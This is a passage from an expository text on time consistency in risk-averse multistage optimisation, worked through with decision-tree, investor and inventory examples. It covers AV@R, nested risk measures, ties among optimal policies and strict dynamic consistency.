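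Some solutions fail even the weak test. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, announces a strategy first and the other responds to it. Suppose player 1 announces two fixed moves in the game above, with x again starting at 7. His best announcement is −7/6 in each round, to which player 2 responds with −7/3, leaving x = 3.5. Both players have followed the plan, but player 1 would now rather add −1.75 than −7/6. He announced the smaller move to make player 2 reduce x by more, and once she has done so he no longer benefits from keeping his promise. His preferences have not changed, since he minimises the same sum of squares throughout. *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) credits Simaan and Cruz with first observing this problem in 1973. *Deterministic Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2022) uses a different open-loop solution, which is weakly time consistent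 because it remains a solution along its own path.

A single decision maker can fail the weak test too if her later objectives ignore what she has already achieved. In *Back to the Future*, Anthony, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) study a vehicle that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The initial objective depends on how close the vehicle ever gets to the target, and on how close it comes to the obstacle before then. One existing method plans a route to the target and then lets the vehicle drift, often into the obstacle. The drifting doesn't affect the initial objective. But the objective at a later time counts only the positions still to come, so once the vehicle has passed the target, turning back would be better than drifting, which makes the plan time inconsistent.

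Anthony and colleagues treat this as a defect in the plan, which is correct for a vehicle that should stay safe. But when a delivery only has to arrive once, the mistake seems to be in the later objective, because it does not count a delivery already made.

### Shapiro's criterion

Multistage optimisation already requires that a decision not depend on chance events that are still unknown. Shapiro adds the rule that a decision should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. A policy that breaks the first rule cannot be carried out, but one that breaks only Shapiro's rule is still usable, and he describes his rule as a further consideration to keep in mind.

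AV@R of the total cost breaks Shapiro's rule. One can write it as

AV@R(Z) = minimum over r of { r + E[(Z − r)₊] / (1 − α) },

where (Z − r)₊ is the part of the cost above a threshold r. The decision maker chooses r at the root, together with her policy, and the best r depends on every scenario in the tree. With α = 1/2 and k = 0, she plans to gamble and the best threshold is 0. Now let k be 9. Safe costs 9 in all four states, so its value at the root is 9, while the worst half under Gamble costs 10 and 9, with a mean of 9.5. She now plans to play safe, and the best threshold is 9. Her plan for A has changed because of the cost at B, which she cannot incur once she is at A.

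Shapiro then attached an objective to every node and turned the idea into two formal conditions. The first is that, from each later node onward, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal for that node's objective. This is essentially the definition Pichler and colleagues later adopted. The second is that the best value at a node can be computed from the current cost and the best values at the next stage. The second condition implies the first and yields dynamic programming equations. Expected cost satisfies the second condition, as do rules built stage by stage, such as nested AV@R.

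The informal criterion and the formal definition can still disagree. Suppose she keeps the threshold from the root and, at A, minimises the expected excess of cost over it. With k = 0 the threshold is 0, so the expected excess is 5 for Gamble and 9 for Safe, and she gambles as planned. With k = 9 the threshold is 9, so the expected excess is 0.5 for Gamble and 0 for Safe, and she plays safe as planned. Her policy is time consistent with respect to these later objectives in both cases, but her decision at A depends on k.

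In the opposite case, she applies AV@R afresh at A. Her decision then depends only on the states that can still occur, as Shapiro's criterion requires, and she always chooses Safe. But with k = 0 her original plan was to gamble, so that plan is not time consistent. The criterion restricts what may influence a decision, while the definition compares a plan with later objectives already chosen.

Dynamic programming equations are not enough to satisfy the criterion either. Shapiro writes such equations for AV@R by carrying the threshold forward as an extra variable. They give the optimal policy, but the threshold contains information about scenarios that can no longer occur.

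### What an inconsistent plan costs an investor

Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), who quantify the damage from time inconsistency in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, call a policy time consistent if and only if the decision maker will actually carry out her planned decisions. This is slightly stricter than the definition above, since someone with two equally good options might drop her plan while it is still optimal.

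Their investor starts with a wealth of 1 and invests over two periods. A safe asset keeps its value. A risky asset doubles or loses half its value in each period, with equal probability. If cost is the negative of final wealth, she minimises

(1 − λ) × expected cost + λ × AV@R of cost,

with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95. She applies the same formula again after the first period, using what she knows by then. Each of the four final states has a probability of 1/4, so the worst 5% of cases lies within a single state and AV@R is simply the worst-case cost.

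At the root, she plans to put half her money in the risky asset. If the asset doubles, her wealth will be 1.5, and she plans to put all of it in the risky asset. If the asset halves, her wealth will be 0.75, and she plans to keep all of it safe. But when the asset has doubled and she solves the problem again, she puts everything in the safe asset instead.

From the root, the worst case is a final wealth of 0.75, which she already faces if the first period goes badly. Risking everything after a good first period can also leave her with 0.75, but no less, so it raises the average without lowering the worst case. After a good first period, the worst case is the worst outcome still possible from there. Keeping the money safe then has a value of −1.5, and risking it has a value of −1.3125.

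| Policy | Costs in the four final states | Expected cost | Worst case | Objective at the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | −3, −0.75, −0.75, −0.75 | −1.3125 | −0.75 | −1.031 |
| Implemented | −1.5, −1.5, −0.75, −0.75 | −1.125 | −0.75 | −0.9375 |
| Everything safe throughout | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Rudloff and colleagues measure the loss as the difference between the planned and implemented objectives, as a share of the planned one, which is 9.09% here. The last row of the table shows that she would have done better never to invest in the risky asset. Her first decision made sense only as part of a plan she was not going to follow. When Rudloff and colleagues replace her objective with a nested version, she keeps everything in the safe asset from the start.

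Expected cost and the worst case are each dynamically consistent when used alone, so in this example the inconsistency comes from mixing them. The study repeats the calculation for values of λ from 0 to 1 and for horizons of two to ten periods. This table gives the loss for some of these combinations.

| λ | 2 periods | 5 periods | 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 2.60% | 0.63% | 0.08% |
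| 0.5 | 9.09% | 29.24% | 28.12% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 40.78% | 51.80% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 10.81% | 67.58% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 63.09% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The largest loss in the study is 67.58%, at λ = 0.8 over ten periods. A cautious investor can therefore have no loss over a short horizon but a very large one over a longer horizon. The losses are zero at λ = 1, where she minimises AV@R alone. Rudloff and colleagues explain that an investor this cautious both plans and chooses to hold only the safe asset in this market. The zeros do not show that AV@R is safe to use in this way, since minimising AV@R alone led the investor to abandon Gamble on the decision tree above.

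These percentages measure the loss by the investor's objective at the root. Switching to the safe asset is an improvement by the objective she has after a good first period. The percentages also apply only if she does not foresee the switch. If she foresaw it in the two-period example, each unit of money she put in the risky asset at the start would raise her objective at the root by 0.125, so she would hold only the safe asset, as she does under the nested rule.

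An investor may still hesitate to adopt a nested objective because she finds it hard to interpret. *On the economic interpretation of time consistent risk averse dynamic stochastic programming* (Rudloff, Street and Valladão, 2011) shows that the objective's value is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount she would accept in place of her uncertain final wealth. The value at each intermediate node is also a certainty equivalent, so she can read it as what her portfolio is worth to her at that node.

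## Why do the two agree when the optimal policy is unique, and not otherwise?

If the decision maker's preferences are dynamically consistent and her problem has only one optimal policy, that policy is time consistent. Shapiro and Pichler prove this for total costs, and Pichler and colleagues state it for streams of costs.

The condition that there is only one optimal policy is easy to forget. Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018), in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs*, report a belief that building a rule stage by stage, as in nested AV@R, was enough to make optimal policies time consistent, and they give a counterexample. Even so, Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, first call it well known that the nested formulation is time consistent, and add the necessary qualification a few sentences later.

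*Beyond CVaR* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with risk-averse objectives, errs slightly in the other direction by stating that, without further conditions, dynamic consistency implies a time consistent policy "only when the optimal policy is unique". But some ties are harmless. Suppose the decision maker uses expected cost and Safe costs 5 instead of 9. Safe and Gamble are then equally good at both the root and A, so both are time consistent. Time consistency can fail when policies tie at the root but not at a later node.

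### The proof

Let P be the only optimal policy, and suppose that it is not time consistent.

1. At some node v of a later stage t, she could then do better than P. Given her decision one stage earlier, another continuation has a lower value at v than the rest of P.
2. Make a new policy Q by pasting. Q follows P everywhere except at v and the nodes after it, where it follows the better continuation.
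3. At v, Q has a lower value than P. At every other node of stage t, P and Q have the same remaining costs and therefore the same value. So Q is at least as good as P at every node of stage t.
4. P and Q also have the same costs before stage t. By dynamic consistency, Q is at least as good as P at the root.
5. Since P is optimal, Q must be optimal too. But Q differs from P, because their values at v differ. The problem therefore has two optimal policies, which contradicts the assumption.

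Shapiro's *Interchangeability principle and dynamic equations in risk averse stochastic programming* reaches the same result for two-stage problems from the opposite direction, starting with the second-stage decision that minimizes the objective in each state. No other choice of second-stage decisions gives a lower value in any state, so this one is optimal under any monotone rule. If only one choice is optimal, it must therefore be the one that is best in every state. Shapiro's argument requires a minimizing decision to exist in every state, whereas pasting requires only a better one.

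### Where the assumptions enter

Step 2 assumes that Q is feasible. Shapiro and Pichler ensure this by letting the decisions available at each stage depend only on the previous decision and the chance events so far. If older decisions matter too, the previous decision can include a record of them.

This step can fail when a constraint applies to the policy as a whole. Suppose she minimises expected cost with k = 0, but a regulator rejects any plan that, seen from the root, has more than a 20% chance of costing 10 or more. Gamble has a 25% chance, so Safe is the only plan allowed and is therefore uniquely optimal. If the regulator does not check again at A, she can choose freely there, and Gamble has the lower expected cost (5 against 9). Safe is therefore not time consistent, although expected cost is dynamically consistent. Pichler and colleagues mention a constrained decision problem, published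 by Haviv in 1996, whose optimal solution also violates Bellman's principle.

Step 3 assumes that the value at a node depends only on costs that can still arise there. Otherwise, a change of plan at A could affect the value at B.

Step 4 requires the earlier costs to be equal, and they are, because P and Q differ only from v onwards. If her rules apply to total costs, they must also be translation equivariant, so that the costs she has already incurred do not affect her ranking at stage t.

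Shapiro and Pichler's theorem for total costs fails without translation equivariance, which they do not list as a condition. The earlier example with the expected square is a counterexample when she has already paid 10 at the root, Safe costs 6, and k = 0. At the root, the expected square of the total is (256 + 100)/2 = 178 for Safe and (400 + 100 + 100 + 100)/4 = 175 for Gamble, so Gamble is the only optimal policy. At A, where she counts only the costs still to come, she prefers Safe, as before. Her preferences satisfy the total-cost version of dynamic consistency and her optimal policy is unique, but it is not time consistent. Pichler and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the definition for streams.

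Uniqueness also has to be defined so that events of probability zero don't matter. Shapiro gives the example of an expected cost in which one state has probability zero. The decision in that state does not affect the expected cost, so if the decision maker has a choice there, every choice is optimal and the optimal policy is never strictly unique. Two policies should therefore count as the same if they differ only on events of probability zero, and later optimality should be required only with probability one. If chance can produce a continuous range of outcomes, every individual node may have probability zero. The improvement in step 1 must then be available on a set of nodes with positive probability, and the pasting changes the policy on that whole set.

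The meaning of "probability one" is less clear when the decision maker is unsure of the probabilities. Xin and Goldberg (2013), in *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints*, study an inventory manager who knows only the mean, variance and range of demand at each stage. A level of demand may be possible under one distribution that fits these facts and impossible under another. Xin and Goldberg require later decisions to be optimal with probability one under every distribution in the set, since the manager believes any of them could be the true one. They point out that many earlier papers overlook this question, which does not arise if all the distributions allow the same outcomes.

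The proof also works when there are several optimal policies, as long as they all have the same stream of costs, because P and Q have different values at v and so must have different costs. For example, suppose that k = 5 and that at B she can pay from either of two bank accounts. Under nested AV@R with α = 1/2 she has two optimal policies, which both choose Safe at A and differ only in the account. They cost the same in every state, and both are time consistent.

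### A tie on the decision tree

Now let k = 12 and keep nested AV@R with α = 1/2, so each application again gives the value of the worse branch.

| Nested AV@R, α = 1/2, k = 12 | From the root | At A | At B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Gamble | 12 | 10 | 12 |

Both policies are optimal at the root, but only Safe is optimal at A, so Gamble is not time consistent. Ordinary AV@R gave the same values with k = 12. In that case, her dynamically inconsistent preferences could explain why Gamble was not time consistent, but under nested AV@R her preferences are dynamically consistent.

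Applying the proof to Gamble shows where it stops working. The better continuation at A is Safe, and substituting it into Gamble gives the policy Safe. Dynamic consistency requires Safe to be no worse than Gamble at the root, and the two are equally good there. Both policies are therefore optimal, which is a contradiction only if the optimal policy is unique.

At the root, the value of Safe is the larger of 9 and k, and the value of Gamble is the larger of 10 and k, so they tie whenever k is at least 10. Under expected cost, by contrast, the two policies tie only if Safe costs exactly 5, and then they also tie at A.

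### Waste in two stages

One could still defend Gamble at A, since it has a lower average cost than Safe and is worse in only one of the two states. An example from Shapiro leaves no room for such a defence. The decision maker first chooses a number x and pays x. She then learns which of two states has occurred and pays y₁ in the first state or y₂ in the second. She judges plans by their worst case, so her problem is to minimise

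x + max(y₁, y₂)

subject to x ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x and y₂ ≥ x + 1.

Since y₂ is at least x + 1, the objective is at least 2x + 1. Its lowest possible value is 1, which requires x = 0 and y₂ = 1. But y₁ can be any number from 0 to 1, because it does not affect the maximum. Shapiro picks y₁ = 1/2, which is optimal at the first stage. In the first state, however, y₁ = 0 would be better, so only the plan with y₁ = 0 is time consistent.

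With more states, an optimal plan can have her overpay in more of them. In Shapiro's general version, the state is a number ω from a set whose largest member is 1, and she must pay at least x + ω. With x = 0, any continuous payment rule is optimal if the payment is always between ω and 1. If ω can be any number from 0 to 1, one optimal plan is to pay 1 in every state, although she needs to pay that much only when ω = 1.

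### Waste in three stages

Shapiro and Ugurlu's counterexample has three stages. Chance leads from the root to one of two nodes, and from each node to one of two final states, with equal probabilities throughout. The decision maker acts only in the final state, where she chooses a number between 1 and 2. Her cost is that number in the two states after the first node, and four times that number in the two states after the second. At every node she judges policies by their worst-case cost, and these preferences are dynamically consistent.

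| Decisions in the four states | Costs | Worst case from the root | Worst case at the first node | Worst case at the second node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

She must choose 1 in the last two states to keep the worst case down to 4. In the first two states even the highest number gives a value of only 2, so her choices there do not affect the value at the root. Any pair of numbers between 1 and 2 is therefore optimal for these two states, but only the pair where both numbers are 1 gives a time consistent policy. A computer program that stops at the first optimal policy it finds could return any other pair.

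Shapiro and Ugurlu extend the example to nested AV@R. They use α for the share of worst cases, which is 1 − α in the notation used here, so their condition becomes α > 1/2 in our notation. Because each node has two equally likely branches, α = 1/2 is also enough.

### Why the waste is free

In all these examples, the objective at the root gives no marginal weight to the node where the waste occurs. The value of a coherent rule is the highest expected cost over a set of probabilities, and the probabilities that attain this maximum act as weights. If only one set of weights attains it, a slight increase in the cost in one state raises the value by about that amount times the state's weight.

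The worst case puts all the weight on the highest-cost states. In Shapiro and Ugurlu's example these are the last two states, so the first node has a weight of zero. In Shapiro's two-stage example, all the weight is on the second state, and on the tree with k = 12, it is on B. Costs at A would affect the value at the root only if the value at A rose above 12.

Shapiro and Pichler's work on weights explains why a saving at such a node does not lower the value at the root. Suppose a wasteful policy's value is the average of its costs under a set of weights that puts no weight on the node where the waste occurs. Removing the waste leaves this average unchanged, because the only costs that fall have no weight. The new value cannot be below this average, since the rule takes the highest average over the whole set of probabilities. It also cannot be above the old value, since no cost has risen.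 The value at the root therefore stays the same. For Gamble on the tree, the same argument applies to the values at the two nodes, with the value at A falling from 10 to 9.

AV@R with α strictly between 0 and 1 can also give zero weights, because it counts only the worst cases. With two equally likely branches, the better one has no weight at α = 1/2 but a weight of 1/3 at α = 1/4. On the tree with k = 12 and α = 1/4, the nested value at the root is 11 for Safe and about 10.2 for Gamble, so the tie is gone. She prefers Gamble both at the root and at A. But α = 1/4 does not prevent ties on every tree, because at a node with four equally likely branches it gives the best branch no weight.

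Zero weights are even more common when she is unsure of the probabilities and knows only a few averages. Shapiro considers the highest expected cost over all distributions that match q known averages. At least one worst-case distribution puts all its probability on no more than q + 1 outcomes. For Xin and Goldberg's inventory manager, who knows the mean and variance of demand, this means at most three levels of demand at each stage, even if demand can take any value in a wide range. Such a distribution gives no weight to most levels of demand, so her assessment may not penalise a poor decision that she plans for one of them.

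The neglected costs can also belong to a later stage instead of an unlikely or inexpensive state. This can happen under the rule described earlier, which values a stream by its largest cost at any single stage. A household that uses this rule and pays 20 this month is indifferent today to whether next month's bill is 5 or 15. Next month, when only the new bill counts, it will prefer to pay 5.

### How much the waste matters

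The waste does not change the value at the root, but at the node itself it can be as large as the costs elsewhere allow. Suppose that k = 1,000 on the tree and that she has a third option at A, which costs 900 in both states. Under nested AV@R with α = 1/2, all three policies have a value of 1,000 at the root, so a plan to pay 900 is optimal even though this option costs 100 times as much as Safe at A. Under expected cost, choosing it instead of Safe would raise the value at the root by 445.5.

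If she can revise her plan, this waste need not worry her. When she reaches A, she will switch to a better option, and dynamic consistency ensures that the switch does not make the policy worse under the objective she had at the root. By contrast, the investor's revisions in Rudloff and colleagues' study lowered the plan's value under her original objective. The danger in a tie is that someone else, or a machine, will carry out the original plan without reconsidering it.

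Xin and Goldberg take a stricter view. They call a problem weakly time consistent if at least one optimal policy is time consistent, and strongly time consistent if every optimal policy is. (Game theorists use the same terms to distinguish whether players have followed the plan so far.) Xin and Goldberg consider it undesirable for even one policy to be optimal at first and suboptimal later, because decision makers might choose that policy and then refuse to carry it out. They concede that requiring strong time consistency is stringent. The requirement makes sense for an organisation that must agree on a plan long before carrying it out, but it seems excessive for someone who solves the problem again at every node.

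Whether a decision counts as waste can also depend on the rule she uses later. Shapiro and Li show how to construct later rules that make a given policy time consistent, provided that no alternative is uniformly better. Gamble meets this condition because Safe costs more in one of the two states after A. The policy 2, 2, 1, 1 does not, because choosing 1 instead of 2 saves exactly 1 in both states after the first node, and any translation equivariant rule would count that saving in full. Shapiro and Li's construction is of limited help to someone who already has firm preferences, though, because it fits the rules to the policy by subtracting the policy's own costs before assessing any alternative.

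### Strictly convex costs do not help

Under expected cost, strictly convex costs rule out ties if the decision maker can mix any two feasible policies. Strict convexity means that a mix of two different decisions costs less than the average of their costs. A mix of two equally good policies would therefore have a lower expected cost than either, so there can be only one optimal policy, apart from differences on events of probability zero.

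Strictly convex costs do not guarantee a unique optimal policy under the worst case. If each decision in Shapiro and Ugurlu's example is replaced by its square, a decision x costs x² in the first two states and 4x² in the last two. These costs are strictly convex, and each state has a single lowest-cost decision. The policy 2, 2, 1, 1 costs 4 in every state, so its worst case from the root is 4. The policy 1, 1, 1, 1 has the same worst case, and both are still optimal. At the first node, however, 2, 2, 1, 1 costs 4 when 1 is possible, which is a larger waste than with linear costs.

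Mixing these two policies reduces the cost in the first two states compared with 2, 2, 1, 1, but the last two states still cost 4, so the worst case stays the same. Strict convexity makes the optimal choice unique when a decision affects the cost in every state, because the maximum of finitely many strictly convex functions of the same variable is also strictly convex. A first-stage decision may affect every state, but later decisions affect only the states that can still occur, and the test of time consistency applies to these later decisions. With the same squared costs, the only policy that minimizes expected cost is to choose 1 in every state.

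## Which conditions make every optimal policy time-consistent?

Expected cost never produces a harmful tie, because extra cost at any node that can occur raises the average. Strict dynamic consistency requires the same of other preference systems. Pichler and colleagues define it as dynamic consistency with an added condition on any two cost streams Z and Z′ that are identical before stage t. If Z is at least as good as Z′ at every node of stage t, and better at a node that can occur, then the same must be true at every earlier stage. Z must therefore be better at the root, which is the only node of its stage.

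Nested AV@R with α = 1/2 violates this clause on the tree with k = 12. Safe is better than Gamble at A (9 versus 10) and equally good at B, but both have a value of 12 at the root.

If a preference system is strictly dynamically consistent, every optimal policy is time consistent. Shapiro and Pichler prove this by pasting policies, as before. If an optimal policy P is not time consistent, the pasted policy Q is better than P at a node that can occur and equally good at the other nodes of that stage. The strict clause then makes Q better than P at the root, which contradicts the optimality of P.

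The proof does not require the optimal policy to be unique, but it does require Q to be feasible, and Q was not feasible under the regulator's 20% limit.

If preferences are dynamically consistent, the strict clause is necessary for every optimal policy to be time-consistent in every problem. Suppose the clause fails for Z and Z′, so that Z is better at one node of a later stage and no worse at the stage's other nodes, but the two tie at the root. Let the decision-maker choose between the two continuations at each node of that stage. Every available policy is then at least as good as Z′ and no better than Z at each node, so by dynamic consistency all the policies tie at the root. The policy that always continues with Z′ is therefore optimal, but it is not time-consistent because Z is better at one node.

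### Is the weaker clause still needed?

The proof used only the strict clause, so one may wonder why the definition also includes ordinary dynamic consistency. For translation equivariant rules on total costs, the strict clause implies it. Suppose ρₜ(Z) ≤ ρₜ(Z′) at every node of stage t. Subtract a small amount ε from Z in every state. By translation equivariance,

ρₜ(Z − ε) = ρₜ(Z) − ε < ρₜ(Z′) at every node of stage t.

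The strict clause now applies, and it gives

ρₛ(Z) − ε = ρₛ(Z − ε) ≤ ρₛ(Z′) at every node of stage s.

This holds for every positive ε, however small, so ρₛ(Z) ≤ ρₛ(Z′).

Without translation equivariance, the strict clause can hold alone. Suppose that at A and B the decision maker rounds expected cost up to a whole number, and at the root she averages the two rounded values and adds a tenth of the exact expected cost. An improvement in a rounded value lowers the average by at least 0.5, and a change in the exact expected cost can offset less than 0.05 of that, so the strict clause holds. But if two plans cost the same at B, and one costs 8.2 at A while the other costs 8.6, she is indifferent between them at A and B but prefers the cheaper one at the root. Ordinary dynamic consistency would require indifference at the root too. Her optimal policies are still all time consistent, because the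 plan she prefers at the root is also among the best at A.

### Strictly monotone rules

A rule is strictly monotone if raising the cost in any state that can occur, without lowering it in another, always raises the value. A recursive system of strictly monotone rules is strictly dynamically consistent. The proof is the earlier one for monotone rules, with a strict inequality replacing the weak one. Building the system backwards from strictly monotone one-step rules is also enough, since a chain of such rules is strictly monotone too. Shapiro reaches a similar result through dynamic programming. On a finite tree, with one-step rules that are continuous, translation equivariant and strictly monotone, a policy is optimal exactly when its decision at each node solves the dynamic programming equation for that node.

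### A test for convex rules

Checking strict monotonicity directly would mean comparing endless pairs of cost patterns. For convex rules there is a test based on subgradients. With finitely many states, a subgradient at a cost pattern Z is a set of weights wᵢ, one for each state i, such that

ρ(Z′) ≥ ρ(Z) + Σ wᵢ(Z′ᵢ − Zᵢ) for every other pattern Z′.

For a coherent rule, the subgradients at Z are the probabilities that give Z its highest expected cost. These are the weights that explained the free waste in the previous section. Shapiro and Pichler show that a convex monotone rule is strictly monotone if and only if every subgradient at every cost pattern gives positive weight to every state that can occur. If the states form a continuous range, the weights must be positive everywhere except on a set of probability zero.

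Suppose all weights are positive and Z′ costs more than Z in some states and no less in any. The sum in the inequality is then positive, so ρ(Z′) > ρ(Z). Conversely, suppose a subgradient at Z gives some state zero weight, and let Z′ be Z with the cost in that state lowered by 1. The sum is then zero, so ρ(Z′) ≥ ρ(Z). Monotonicity gives ρ(Z′) ≤ ρ(Z), so the values are equal and the rule is not strictly monotone.

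Checking every subgradient is important because one can have only positive weights while another has a zero weight. If two states both cost 5, for example, the worst case has many subgradients, including (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0). The subgradient (1, 0) gives the second state zero weight, and lowering that state's cost to 4 leaves the worst case at 5.

Shapiro gives a version of the test for cases where the decision maker has no single probability distribution that determines which sets of states have probability zero. This version assumes that costs vary continuously with the state, and it requires every subgradient to give positive weight to every open set of states, such as an interval of demand without its endpoints.

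### Which rules pass

| Rule | Weights | Strictly monotone? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The probabilities themselves | Yes |
| Entropic rule, γ positive and finite | Proportional to probability × exp(γ × cost) | Yes |
| Worst case | Can all be on one state with the highest cost | No, with two or more states |
| AV@R, α above 0 | Can be zero outside the worst share 1 − α | No, if some state has a probability of α or less |
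| Highest expected cost given q known averages | Can all be on q + 1 states | No, with more than q + 1 states |

The entropic rule can give a state very little weight and still meet the condition. With γ = 1, the state at A in which Gamble costs nothing has a weight of about 0.00005. On the tree with k = 12, the values at the root are 11.36 for Safe and 11.37 for Gamble, and at A they are 9 and 9.31. Safe therefore has the lower cost at both points, although the difference at the root is small.

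Shapiro and Pichler write that AV@R is not strictly monotone for any α strictly between 0 and 1. This is right if states can be arbitrarily unlikely, as they are when demand varies continuously, but on a finite tree AV@R is strictly monotone if α is small enough. AV@R can raise the weight of a state with probability p to at most p/(1 − α). The other states can carry all the weight only if (1 − p)/(1 − α) is at least 1, which means that p is at most α. AV@R is therefore strictly monotone when α is smaller than the probability of every state. On the decision tree, each branch has probability 1/2, so one-step AV@R is strictly monotone with α = 1/4 but not with α = 1/2. No positive α works for every tree, since a tree that is longer or has more branches may have a branch with probability below α.

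The result for known averages holds because the worst-case distribution on at most q + 1 states, described earlier, is a subgradient. Suppose demand can be 0, 1 or 2 and a manager knows only that its mean is 1, so q = 1. If the costs at these levels are 4, 3 and 6, the worst-case distribution gives 0 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each, for an expected cost of 5. The cost at a demand of 1 could rise from 3 to 5 without changing the worst-case expected cost.

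### Mixing in expected cost

A simple way to make a rule strictly monotone is to mix it with expected cost. Shapiro and Pichler point out that

λ × expected cost + (1 − λ) × AV@R

is strictly monotone for any λ above 0. Every state then has a weight of at least λ times its probability, whatever AV@R does.

On the tree with α = 1/2, the mixed one-step rule gives the costlier branch a weight of 1 − λ/2 and the cheaper branch a weight of λ/2, which are 0.95 and 0.05 when λ = 0.1. Gamble then has a value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 at A, so with k = 12 its value at the root is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 9.5 = 11.875. Safe has a lower value at the root, 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 9 = 11.85, so the two policies no longer tie and Safe is the only optimal one.

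| Weight λ on expected cost, k = 12 | Safe, root | Gamble, root | Safe, at A | Gamble, at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 11.85 | 11.875 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 9 | 5 |

The remedy also changes her preferences at A. At λ = 0.2 she is indifferent there, and the tie at the root no longer causes inconsistency. Above 0.2 she prefers Gamble at both dates. Her policies are still time consistent, but she now takes a risk that she rejected under AV@R alone. A person who adds expected cost only to break ties should therefore choose a small λ.

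A small λ has a practical drawback, though, because the difference between the policies at the root is the difference at A multiplied by λ/2. With λ = 0.1 it is 0.025, or about 0.2% of the total, so a program that accepts any plan within 0.5% of the best could still return Gamble. The difference shrinks further in longer trees. If the whole tree were the cheaper branch of one more chance step, the difference at the new root would be only 0.00125. The theorem covers only exactly optimal policies, and a nearly optimal plan can still do much worse than the best choice at a node with little weight.

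She also has to apply the mixture at every step. If she instead applies it to total cost at each node, her rules are strictly monotone but not recursive. With λ = 0.1, α = 1/2 and k = 0, the values at the root are 8.55 for Safe and 4.75 for Gamble, so she plans to gamble. At A they are 9 and 9.5, so she abandons that plan. The investor studied by Rudloff and colleagues, whose objective also mixed AV@R with expected cost, had the same problem.

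### Which nodes have to count?

The strict clause must exclude nodes that can never occur, since an improvement there should not matter today. When the probabilities are known, these are the nodes with probability zero. Decision theorists often start from preferences instead of probabilities, and then they need another way to identify these nodes.

Epstein and Schneider's axiom, described earlier in its weak form, also requires today's preference to be strict if tomorrow's is strict throughout some event that is not null. An event is null for a person if changing the outcomes in it never affects her ranking of options. When she values each cost by its highest expected value over a set of probability distributions, a state is null only if every distribution in the set gives it zero probability. If even one gives it positive probability, a large enough cost in that state will raise the value.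 This agrees with Xin and Goldberg, who require every distribution the manager considers possible to count.

By this definition, A is not null on the tree with k = 12, even under nested AV@R with α = 1/2, because a cost of 15 in both states after A would raise the value at the root to 15. Nested AV@R therefore violates the strict part of the axiom as well.

The set of excused nodes must not depend on the costs she is comparing. If nodes with no weight in a particular comparison were also excused, A would be excused and nested AV@R would pass. But Gamble would still be optimal at the root and worse than Safe at A, so passing would no longer guarantee that every optimal policy is time-consistent.

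A decision maker who is unsure of the probabilities can satisfy the strict clause if her set of probabilities is closed and rectangular, and every member gives every state a positive probability. The earlier set that allowed any probability between 0.4 and 0.6 at each node meets these conditions, because every branch has a probability of at least 0.4. With k = 12, the values at the root are 10.8 for Safe and 9.6 for Gamble, and at A they are 9 and 6. When the probabilities are known, the preferences of Kreps and Porteus also satisfy the strict clause, because their two-way consistency axiom rules out a strict preference tomorrow becoming indifference today.

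### How common harmful ties are in inventory problems

Failing the test means that some problem has a harmful tie, though a given problem may not. *Time inconsistency of optimal policies of distributionally robust inventory models* (Shapiro and Xin, 2017) examines how often such ties arise in a standard two-period problem. A manager orders stock at the start of each period and then learns the demand. She pays for each unit she orders, for each unit of demand she cannot meet at once, and for each unit left over. Unmet demand and leftover stock carry over to the next period.

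Under a base-stock policy, an inventory manager orders up to a fixed level whenever her stock is below it. If she minimises expected cost, every optimal policy is time consistent. If she instead uses a nested rule based on the highest expected cost over a set of distributions, at least one optimal base-stock policy is time consistent, and every time consistent policy is a base-stock policy. Shapiro and Xin ask when time inconsistent optimal policies also exist.

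They first suppose that she knows the range of first-period demand and its first n moments, which are the averages of demand, of its square, and so on. Let φ(d) be the cost if first-period demand is d and she makes the best decisions afterwards. The worst expected value of φ is the lowest expected value of any polynomial of degree at most n that is nowhere below φ. The known moments are enough to calculate each polynomial's expected value. The worst distributions put probability only on demands where the lowest such polynomial equals φ. At any other demand the polynomial exceeds φ, and she can waste up to the difference without raising the worst expected cost.

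Shapiro and Xin prove that, except in borderline cases where the moments allow only one distribution, every optimal policy is time consistent if no optimal polynomial leaves such a gap, and otherwise infinitely many are not.

A small example shows both outcomes. First-period demand is between 0 and 2 with a mean of 1, and second-period demand is certain to be 5. Each unit short or left over costs 1. Orders cost 0.1 per unit in the first period and nothing in the second.

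Suppose she starts with 1 unit. Her best first decision is to order nothing, and φ(d) is the distance between d and 1. In the worst distribution, demand is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the worst expected cost is 1. The polynomial is the constant 1, which touches φ only at 0 and 2. If demand is 1, she should order 5 units for the second period. But a plan to order 6 in that case and pay 1 for the leftover unit has the same value at the start, so it is also optimal.

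If she starts with 3 units, she always has stock left after the first period. Then φ(d) = 3 − d, which is a polynomial of degree 1, so there is no gap. Its expected value is 2 under every distribution with a mean of 1. For any demand, at least one of these distributions gives it positive probability, so waste at that demand raises the worst expected cost. Every optimal policy is therefore time consistent, even though the rule is not strictly monotone.

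Shapiro and Xin's theorem implies that if she knows only the range of demand, there are always infinitely many optimal policies that are not time consistent. The same is true if she also knows one or more moments and her best first-period stock level is strictly inside the range of demand. In that case φ has a kink where demand equals the stock, and a polynomial has no kinks. Every optimal policy is time consistent if she knows at least one moment and her best first-period level is at least as high as the largest possible demand but no higher than the base-stock level for the second period. The example with 3 units meets these conditions.

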